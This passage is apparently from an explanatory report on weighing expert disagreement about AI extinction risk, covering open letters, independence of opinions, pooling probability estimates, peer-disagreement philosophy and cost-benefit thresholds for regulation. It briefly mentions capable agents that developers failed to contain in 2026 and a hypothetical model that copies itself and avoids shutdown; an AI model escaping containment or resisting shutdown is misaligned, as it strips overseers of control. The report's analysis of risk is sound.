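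| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | That the risk is large, or that governments should pass any particular law |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support | That superintelligence is close |
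| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The US government should support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research | That anyone should slow down now |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% could sign the extinction statement in good faith, since even that small a chance of everyone dying is worth a good deal of effort to reduce. Vardi signed it, although he thinks extinction is very unlikely. Support can also fall when the request is more specific. Altman and Amodei signed the extinction statement but not the later call to prohibit superintelligence, which could have stopped work their companies were doing.

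Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark also helped write a September 2026 paper. Co-authors normally answer for a paper's reasoning as well as its conclusion, so they commit to more than the signers of a letter do. But Pachocki and Clark had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and Bengio had signed all three earlier letters. Anyone who adds up the names on all these documents counts some people several times.

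News reports can make a letter sound stronger than it is. Gold (2026) wrote in CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that the July signers had urged the government to slow AI development, but they had asked only for the means to do so later. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* described the request correctly and also reported how far the signers disagreed in their comments, even though each signature counts the same. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and must slow down to survive.

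The organisers probably wanted wording that both men could accept. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz praises the letter because people could sign it without endorsing a particular view of the risks. He then says it proves that many employees are "terrified" of what might happen next. If his first point is right, the letter can't prove that, because someone who was only mildly concerned could have signed it too. The number of signatures partly measures how well the organisers drafted the letter.

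A letter can be useful even when it is poor evidence of danger. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the statement would establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. A developer that would slow down only if its rivals did has reason to care how many of the rivals' senior staff support coordinating, whatever their reasons.

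### Why people signed the pause letter

Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, asked early signers of the 2023 pause letter why they had signed it (*Why They're Worried*, 2023). They emailed 143 people, mostly from the first names on the list, and received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. They wrote the paper for a course, and it has not been peer-reviewed.

Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". One person, who asked not to be named, hadn't read the whole letter.

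These signatories mainly wanted the letter to get attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, hoped to reach regulators, and said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter would help cautious companies justify their caution. Others wanted the public to notice. All of them thought AI development was moving too fast, but many worried most about current problems such as false information, fraud, lost jobs and people becoming attached to chatbots.

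The 37 signers are a small part of a list that passed 50,000 names within two months, and people with unusual reasons for signing may have been more eager to explain them. The results still show that a reader can't infer signers' beliefs from the text they signed.

The study also shows that signers influence one another. Baeza-Yates expected the letter to have an effect because of who the main signers were. An Anthropic employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* was agreeing with the company's chief executive, who had also signed. How much evidence such a signature adds depends on how much less likely the person would have been to sign if the letter's claims were false.

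### When another voice adds evidence

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A listener who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more from theirs, even if there are thousands of them. Goldman proves this with likelihood ratios. Suppose X believes a claim and Y believes it too:

combined likelihood ratio = (ratio for X alone) × P(Y agrees with X if the claim is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X if it is false)

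A blind follower agrees with X whether X is right or wrong, so the last part is 1 ÷ 1 and Y adds nothing. The same is true if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as he does so equally often in both cases. Y adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree when the claim is true.

Agreement among experts can be much stronger evidence when they decided separately than when they copied one another. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten experts each have a 60% chance of calling AI very dangerous if it is very dangerous and a 40% chance if it isn't. One such opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so a listener who thought the danger 50% likely should now think it 60% likely. If all ten agree and each decided separately, the ratio is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the listener should be 98% sure. If nine of them copied the first, the listener should stay at 60%.

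Experts can talk to each other and still be partly independent. In Goldman's example, someone hears X's reasons, looks for objections X never considered, answers them and then agrees. So Bengio's worry adds evidence to Hinton's if Bengio would have noticed a mistake in Hinton's reasoning. But Goldman thinks a layperson can't assume independence, because people in the same field have often learned from the same third expert. A smaller group can therefore outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and reached their views more independently.

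The philosopher David Coady thinks Goldman's principle is false. In *When experts disagree* (2006), he accepts that going by how many people agree is often a bad idea, but defends it in some cases. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his example of a weather forecaster with a group of sensible followers. The followers may know little about weather but a lot about which forecasters have been right. If so, their choice of this forecaster is evidence that he is good.

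Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good or useless. A good one predicts rain with 80% probability if it is coming and 20% if it isn't, and a useless one predicts rain half the time whatever happens. If rain was an even bet, his forecast raises it to 65%. If his followers convince the listener that he is 90% likely to be good, the same forecast raises it to 77%. (These numbers are invented too.)

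Coady's reply works for weather because people can check a forecaster's predictions every day. People who trust Hinton or LeCun about extinction can't have checked his record on the subject, because there isn't one. They may still be good judges of his honesty or his knowledge of neural networks, so their trust is weak evidence that he is right.

Opinions can also fail to be independent when nobody copies anybody. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines two equally reliable ways of telling a chicken's sex, one from its head movements and one from its walk. One woman uses the first method and judges a chicken to be female, while millions of people use the second and judge it to be male. If nobody ever misapplies a method, an onlooker should still think the chicken is equally likely to be male or female, because the millions all used the same method.

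Barnett concludes that agreement adds no weight when an onlooker could have predicted it with certainty. This applies fairly well to the two groups in the 2023 forecasting project, since each started from its own historical comparison. Someone who knows which comparison a person prefers can guess much of the rest of that person's view, so the tenth person on either side adds little weight.

Agreement among independent experts carries less weight if they all have the same training. In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright (2024) compares ten identical experts who decide separately to one person checking the same evidence ten times. He recommends groups whose members have different skills and can find different faults in a claim. By his reasoning, a machine-learning researcher, a security specialist and someone who has studied how governments handle disasters would make a better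 panel on AI danger than three machine-learning researchers who formed their views separately.

### The effective number of opinions

Statisticians have a formula for how much overlap reduces the value of a crowd. If n people make estimates that are equally accurate on average, and r is the average correlation between their errors, then:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from the variance of the average error. When people's errors are unrelated, this variance is s² ÷ n, where s² is the variance of one person's error. When the errors are correlated, it is s² × (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n. The effective number is how many independent people would give an equally accurate average.

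| People | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 50,000 | 99.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

A thousand people whose errors have a correlation (r) of only 0.1 are worth about ten independent ones. The effective number never exceeds 1 ÷ r, however large the crowd gets. At that correlation, going from 100 people to the 50,000 who signed the pause letter would add less than one independent opinion.

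The r in the formula is the correlation between people's errors, not their opinions. Astronomers agree almost perfectly about the date of the next eclipse because they are all right, so their agreement is no reason to discount them. Researchers can't measure r for AI danger without knowing the true risk. The 2022 forecasting tournament gives a hint, because the experts and the superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI. The two groups had different backgrounds but erred in the same direction, so r is probably well above zero for forecasts of AI progress, and it may be for forecasts of danger.

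### Language models that agree

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the general question from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The models' answers agreed much more closely than people's did.

| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
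| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation, in percentage points | 4.6 | 23.0 |

This agreement is less impressive than it would be among 241 people who had each studied the problem alone, because developers train their models on much of the same text, including news about surveys of AI researchers. The models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk says the answers are not independent judgements and probably reflect an average of what people have written, along with choices developers made in training.

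The models' 10% estimate matches the 2023 median for a version of the question about people losing control of AI, rather than the 5% median for the question they were asked. In 88% of their answers, loss of control was also named as the most likely cause of a catastrophe. This fits the idea of an echo but doesn't prove it.

It fits less well that more expensive models tended to give higher estimates. The typical estimate was 7.0% for a model that cost $0.03 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and 13.2% for one that cost $16. Expensive models are usually more capable, so their higher estimates may reflect better analysis of the danger, or just recall of more of what worried people have written. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers leave published figures out of the training data.

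Until someone does that, a person who asks five chatbots for their p(doom) should count the five answers as roughly one, and mostly second-hand. If researchers start consulting chatbots before they fill in surveys, the survey answers will become less independent too.

### Combining five estimates

Even when people are independent, the answer depends on how someone combines their probabilities. Suppose five people put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. There are three common ways of pooling them:

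| Rule | Result | If the lowest estimate were 0.0000001% | If the highest were 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13% | 13% | 21% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.2% | 0.2% | 3.4% |

The mean is the right answer for a listener who thinks one of the five estimates is correct but has no idea which. Each estimate then has a one-in-five chance of being the true probability, and adding up a fifth of each gives 13%. The drawback is that the most worried person contributes 10 of the 13 points, while the most sceptical can hardly affect the result.

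The median is useful when some people may be exaggerating, since nobody at either end can move it by giving a more extreme number. It also describes the typical member of a group. But it discards information, because it would still be 5% if the two highest estimates were 6% and 7%.

To find the geometric mean of odds, one converts each of the five probabilities to odds, takes the fifth root of their product and converts the result back to a probability. Moving from 0.01% to 1% counts about as much as moving from 1% to 50%, since each multiplies the odds by about 100. Confident sceptics therefore have as much influence as confident pessimists.

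The geometric mean also gives the same result whether people pool their estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose all five learn something that triples the odds of a catastrophe. In either order, the pooled odds triple too, and the result rises from 2.2% to 6.3%. The arithmetic mean gives 31% if they pool first and 23% if they update first.

However, one person's tiny estimate can dominate the result under this rule. The most sceptical participant in the 2023 forecasting project gave an initial estimate of 0.0000001%, and replacing 0.01% with that figure cuts the pooled result by a factor of ten. A single answer of 0% makes the result zero. The AI Impacts survey received answers of both 0% and 100%, so applying the rule to it would require changing some of them first.

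All three rules average people's estimates, which is suitable when people interpret the same evidence differently. When people have separate evidence, the combined estimate can be higher than any individual estimate. If two people both start at 1% and each rises to 5% because of a different discovery, someone who knows about both discoveries should estimate about 22%. This rarely applies to AI leaders, who have mostly read the same papers and heard about the same incidents.

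If a government can't tell which of the five understands AI best, the mean is the easiest rule to defend, unless the government suspects that someone is exaggerating. The rules give results that differ by a factor of six, so a pooled p(doom) means little unless whoever quotes it also names the rule.

### When a consensus reflects knowledge

People may agree because they know something, or because they share a bias or an opponent. In his 2013 article *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller argued that a consensus deserves trust when knowledge is the best explanation for it. He gave three conditions. The people who agree should mean the same thing by their words and use the same standards of evidence. Several different kinds of evidence should appear to support the claim. The group should also be socially diverse, which makes a shared bias a less likely explanation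 for the agreement.

The claim that developers failed to contain some of their most capable agents in 2026 does well on all three criteria. People on both sides mean roughly the same thing by it. The evidence includes the companies' own reports, outside investigations and the damage to Hugging Face. Amodei and LeCun both accept it, despite their opposing commercial interests. An onlooker couldn't easily have predicted their agreement, so the claim also passes Barnett's test.

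Expert agreement gives much less support to the claim that AI has at least a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. AI researchers divide almost evenly on it, and those who accept it don't all mean the same outcome or the same period. They are fairly diverse, including university and company researchers from several countries. But their evidence is less varied than it looks, because the incidents and experiments so far concern much smaller harms, and only theory and analogy connect these to extinction.

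The sceptics' agreement is no better by these standards. LeCun, Ng and Huang all expect people to fix the problems as they appear, but they mostly have one kind of evidence, the history of earlier technologies.

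## What to believe and what to support when experts disagree

Hinton and LeCun have known for years that they disagree, and neither has changed his view much because of it. Philosophers have debated whether it is reasonable to hold firm in this way. They usually start with a simpler case, in which two people are equally good judges and have seen the same evidence.

### Equal judges who disagree

Adam Elga and David Christensen think that discovering such a disagreement should bring both people's opinions much closer together. In the simplest version, the equal weight view, they should average their estimates. If one puts the chance of something at 80% and the other at 20%, both should move to 50%.

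The argument has two premises: before looking into the question, each person thought the other was just as likely to get it right, and the disagreement alone can't show which of them is the better judge. For example, two friends watch many close horse races and disagree about the winner of 100 of them. If one is 70% sure each time that she is right, she should conclude that she was right about 70 times and her friend about 30. She would then have learned that she is the better judge without checking a single result, which is absurd. She can avoid this only by being 50% sure each time.

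Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that splitting the difference makes the original evidence irrelevant. In one of his examples, two people study the same evidence, which supports a probability of 30%. Both misread it, and one arrives at 70% and the other at 90%. They then agree on 80%, which is reasonable under the equal weight view, although neither had a good reason for it.

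Kelly thinks people should base their beliefs on all their evidence, including the original material and the fact that someone competent read it differently. Suppose one person estimates 80%, another estimates 20%, and the original material supports 20%. The second person might raise their estimate a little, but the first should lower theirs a lot.

Kelly's advice is hard to use because the person who said 80% also thinks she read the evidence correctly, so both people can accept his theory and keep their original estimates. The equal weight view is easier to apply but awkward to believe, because its supporters ought to become less confident in it when others reject it, as Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*. In *More Hope for Conciliationism*, Justin still defends moving towards a peer's view, but says that someone has already written an "obituary"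 for the idea.

### Why AI leaders may not be equals

Kelly (2006) counts people as peers on a question only if they are equal in qualities such as intelligence, honesty and thoroughness, and have seen the same evidence and arguments. AI leaders rarely meet the second condition. Amodei sees what Anthropic's models do before LeCun and the public do. Many of the researchers in Field's survey were barely familiar with the idea of instrumental convergence.

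Leaders who disagree about extinction also tend to disagree about related questions. Similarly, two friends at opposite ends of politics who argue about abortion probably also disagree about souls, rights and end-of-life care, so each already expects the other to get abortion wrong. LeCun thinks Hinton is wrong about language models, about whether intelligence brings a wish for power, and about how suddenly AI will advance. Even if LeCun set aside his own view on extinction, he would have no neutral reason to rate Hinton's judgement on the question as highly as his own. Elga would therefore let both men keep their opinions.

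But this allowance is easy to abuse, because members of any closed group could use it to ignore all their critics. It also doesn't help a listener who has no opinion on the surrounding questions and so has as much reason to trust one man as the other.

Some leaders find the opposing view so absurd that they don't think it deserves any weight. That can be reasonable. If two friends split the bill for a modest dinner, and one works out that each owes $28 while the other gets $280, the first can be confident that her friend made the mistake. People who find an answer crazy in that situation are nearly always right. Judgments of this kind about AI have a worse record, as LeCun's failed prediction about objects on tables shows, so Huang's feeling that extinction "makes no sense" is weak evidence.

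### Experts as advisers

Laypeople have to decide how to use an expert's opinion even if they can't decide which expert is right. Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* contrasts treating an expert as an authority, whose word replaces the layperson's own reasons, with treating the expert as an adviser, whose word the layperson weighs along with everything else she knows.

The main argument for obeying authorities is that if an expert is right more often than you are, you will do worse by overruling him. Linda Zagzebski supports this with an experiment in which a light was green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats always guessed green and were right 75% of the time. People guessed green only about 75% of the time, so they were right about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

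Lackey replies that someone who follows an expert except when she knows he is wrong will do even better than someone who always follows him. If a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, a patient can tell that something is wrong only by using what she already knows about pills. When two authorities contradict each other, she can't follow both, so she has to weigh them somehow. Jurors do this when each side in a trial calls its own expert.

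An adviser also has to be able to answer questions. Lackey imagines an oncologist whose trusted colleague tells her only that a patient has pancreatic cancer. She knows the diagnosis, but she shouldn't give it to the patient as an expert, because she couldn't explain it or respond to doubts. Many people who repeat the 10% figure from the AI Impacts survey are in the same position. Hinton can explain why he fears a superintelligence, but he concedes that his percentage is mostly a gut feeling, so his reasons are more useful as advice than his number.

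Lackey says that even a listener who can't tell which expert is more reliable can tell who explains the subject clearly and takes questions seriously. Critics object that a complete novice can't weigh technical testimony at all. Lackey answers that the novice can still have evidence about the expert, such as their training and past results, and may give the expert's word nearly decisive weight.

Her proposal works well for a patient who wants to understand a difficult choice. It helps a voter who needs to know whether AI is dangerous less, because a teacher who is patient and open-minded may still be wrong. Levy's warning about skilled debaters applies here too. Advice about AI is probably most useful for single steps in an argument, where a listener can ask what would have to be true and whether the speaker has answered the obvious objection.

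### Defer, suspend judgement or judge for yourself

At a 2018 conference in San Francisco, Gregory Lewis and Oliver Habryka debated how far people should defer to experts. Lewis, a former doctor, thinks people should nearly always adopt an "idealized expert consensus", giving more weight to the more relevant experts. He thinks they should give their own impression no more weight than that of anyone else who is equally well informed.

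His best argument uses the dispute about whether Iraq had chemical weapons. If a stranger told you he had searched the internet for two hours and concluded that it didn't, you would hardly change your mind, because thousands of people had looked into it, many of them for far longer. Your own conclusion after two hours of searching would be no better than the stranger's. The same goes for someone who has read one book about superintelligence and now feels sure that everyone will die, or that nobody will.

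Habryka, who works on online discussion platforms, accepts much of this in principle but thinks it goes wrong in practice. He first asks who the experts are. Lewis admits that this is hard to answer, and gives the example of whether God exists. Theologians think so, most philosophers don't, and most philosophers of religion do. So a person can choose the group that gives the answer he wants.

A layperson who decides to defer to others on AI danger still has to choose between very different estimates. The medians run from 0.38% for the superforecasters of 2022 to 25% for the 59 safety leaders, a more than sixtyfold difference, though the questions differed somewhat.

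Habryka would rather judge people by how they reach their opinions than by their job titles. He would trust a physicist who had worked on one building over a builder who had put up many before engineers understood forces, because the physicist could work out why an arch stands, while the builder copied whatever stayed up. By this test, Carlsmith deserves more attention than someone who only gives a number, since readers can inspect each step of his argument. Lewis answers that most people overrate the methods of people they know, and that he rarely sees a public record showing that someone's favourite thinkers do better than specialists.

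Habryka also worries about what happens if everyone defers, as in a panicking crowd where people run because others are running and nobody checks for a fire. Lewis's solution is for people to keep two opinions. A researcher can develop and defend her own theory at work, and give the experts' view when someone needs her best guess. Surveys could use this distinction by asking AI researchers separately for their own view and for what they think their colleagues believe.

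Deferring to experts has its faults, but the alternatives are worse for most people. The Harvard event showed how far an hour's talk can move newcomers, so their own verdict may depend heavily on whom they heard last. Suspending judgement is honest, and reasonable when someone asks for a precise number, but a voter who does it still has to choose a candidate. She would do better to accept the experts' range, admit that she can't narrow it much, and ask which policies make sense across most of it.

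### The case against using the numbers

Governments spend other people's money and limit other people's freedom, so they may need better reasons to act than a private person does. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that officials shouldn't base policy on these probability estimates at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise is political. If a government forbids a company to release an open model, it owes the company and its users an explanation that reasonable people could accept. The government must therefore be able to say where its estimate of the risk came from, and they think such an estimate can have only three sources.

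One way to estimate a risk is to look at similar past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the answer might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they choose. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. None of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it.

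The second source is theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. They can also calculate how much dust a large impact would throw up. There is no comparable theory of how technology will progress or how governments will respond to it.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave at least a 12% chance of extinction by 2100, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the forecasters' reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

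A good track record could still justify trusting someone who can't explain a judgement, but they argue that no record could reveal skill at estimating tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second forecaster misstates the probability of only about one event in a hundred, and only slightly, so luck hides the difference. With Brier scores, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% confident that the better forecaster would get the better score.

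This figure depends heavily on the two people forecasting different events. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 80,000 forecasts would be enough. If all the events had true probabilities below 1%, about 800 would be enough. So researchers could test whether someone exaggerates rare risks in general. But they couldn't collect 800 events that resemble extinction by AI, so the objection still rests on the lack of similar past cases.

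Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high. They suspect that forecasters, like AI researchers, are a self-selected group, because people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 0% for something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, so someone with only a vague estimate is safer giving a higher number. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately omit reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people. That may be a fair rule for a court or a legislature, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. The superforecasters of 2022, for example, badly underestimated progress in AI.

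Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor worry about how officials use the numbers. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Others instead multiply a small probability by an enormous loss, which makes almost any restriction look worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God.

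In an essay at AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor urge governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably make the danger worse. Aryeh Englander replied in a comment that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. He added that policies should also make sense if the risk is high.

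### A threshold for action

Another reply is that a government can refuse to state a probability but can't avoid acting on one. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk by a fraction f and cost a fraction c of everything the catastrophe would destroy. If the probability of the catastrophe is p, the expected benefit is p × f, so the measure pays for itself when:

p × f > c, or p > c ÷ f

If a hypothetical measure cuts the risk by a tenth and sacrifices 0.05% of what is at stake, it is worth supporting when the risk is above 0.05% ÷ 10% = 0.5%.

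| Person's estimate of the risk | Expected benefit, as a share of what is at stake | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.05% | −0.04% |
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.05% | +0.05% |
| 20% | 2.00% | 0.05% | +1.95% |

The people who put the risk at 1% and 20% should both support the measure, even though they disagree strongly about the danger. The person who puts it at 0.1% should oppose it. A minister who rejects the measure only because the probabilities are unreliable is acting as if the risk were below 0.5%, and would have to defend that figure too.

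Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can justify choosing 10% over 3%, but deciding on this measure only requires judging whether the risk is above or below 0.5%. Most surveyed groups put it above 0.5%. The superforecasters of 2022 put the risk of extinction slightly below that, so they would have had to look closely at the measure's cost.

The calculation leaves out many things, including the uncertainty in f. We have even less evidence about how much a law would reduce the risk than about how large the risk is. If there is a 30% chance that the law backfires and raises the risk by a tenth, perhaps by moving development to less careful companies, the expected reduction falls to 0.7 × 10% − 0.3 × 10% = 4%. The threshold then rises to 1.25%, and the person who puts the risk at 1% should switch from supporting the law to opposing it.

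It is also unclear what level of risk to measure the reduction from. One commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that scientists can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such starting point, because developers already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. Someone's p(doom) usually includes a guess about what companies and governments will do, so subtracting the effect of a new law may count the same precaution twice.

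Estimating "what is at stake" also requires a moral judgement about whom to count. Counting only people alive today gives a moderate figure, but counting everyone who might ever live gives one so large that the cost of any measure is almost nothing by comparison. The threshold then falls close to zero, as in Pascal's wager.

A measure's total cost doesn't show who bears it. The measure might cost everyone a little or ruin a few developers of open models, and many people would object to the second even if the totals were equal. Delayed medicines count against a measure, and any frauds or hacks it prevents count in its favor.

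### What the threshold implies for regulation

Different measures have different thresholds. The figures in this table are invented too.

| Measure | Cost, as a share of what is at stake | Cut in the risk | Worth it if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators in each company | 0.001% | 2% | 0.05% |
| Safety tests before release | 0.05% | 10% | 0.5% |
| A long halt to the largest training runs | 2% | 40% | 5% |

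On these numbers, the person at 0.1% should support only the evaluators, the person at 1% should add the tests, and the person at 20% should want all three. This may be why Narayanan and Kapoor could agree with *AI 2027* on audits and transparency despite their different views of the future. Audits are cheap and also help with ordinary harms.

In these terms, Brooks's 2017 objection to Musk was that nobody can fill in the table for "regulation" in general. Amodei's proposals are specific enough for each to have its own row, but a calculation would also need an estimate of how much each one, such as a compulsory wait between models, would reduce the danger.

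Huang and Zuckerberg prefer to rely on existing liability law. This adds almost no cost, and it works well when a company can pay for the damage it causes. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $20 trillion of damage (these figures are invented as well). The expected damage is $200 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is at most $10 billion. It therefore has reason to spend only up to $10 billion on prevention, although spending up to $200 billion would be worthwhile for society. If the damage were human extinction, the company would pay nothing. Relying on liability is consistent with Huang's view that the risk of catastrophe is negligible, but not with an estimate of 5%.

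Pacing could reduce the risk more than the other proposals because it gives researchers time to find and fix problems, but it is also the most likely to backfire. Someone who opposes it because they share Zuckerberg's worry about China might change their mind if China agreed to slow down too, but new evidence about extinction might not persuade them. Amodei's call for international cooperation addresses this objection, though he has less influence over China's decisions than over Anthropic's.

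Governments also have to decide when to act. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and others, describes an "evidence dilemma." A government that acts on thin evidence may impose rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, and one that waits for strong evidence may act too late.

Gathering evidence sooner makes the dilemma less severe. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a government puts the risk at 1%, too low to justify the long halt. It expects a year of testing to have a one-in-ten chance of raising its estimate to 8.2%, and otherwise to lower it to 0.2%, which averages out to 1%. If the estimate rises, a halt would bring a net benefit of 0.4 × 8.2% − 2% = 1.28% of what is at stake. A one-in-ten chance of learning this is worth about 0.13%, more than a hundred times the cost of the evaluators in the table. The evaluators would therefore be worth having even if they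 never made a model safer themselves.

Testing first and legislating later works only if the warning arrives while a halt can still work. LeCun expects gradual progress, so he should find that easy to believe and be fairly comfortable with the approach. Amodei has more reason to doubt it, because he thinks AI is already speeding up its own development. A government unsure which of them is right could pass a law now that takes effect only if tests find a specified danger, such as a model that can copy itself and avoid shutdown. This would shorten the delay between the warning and the response. The government would also have to say in advance what evidence would change its mind, which few leaders on either side have done.
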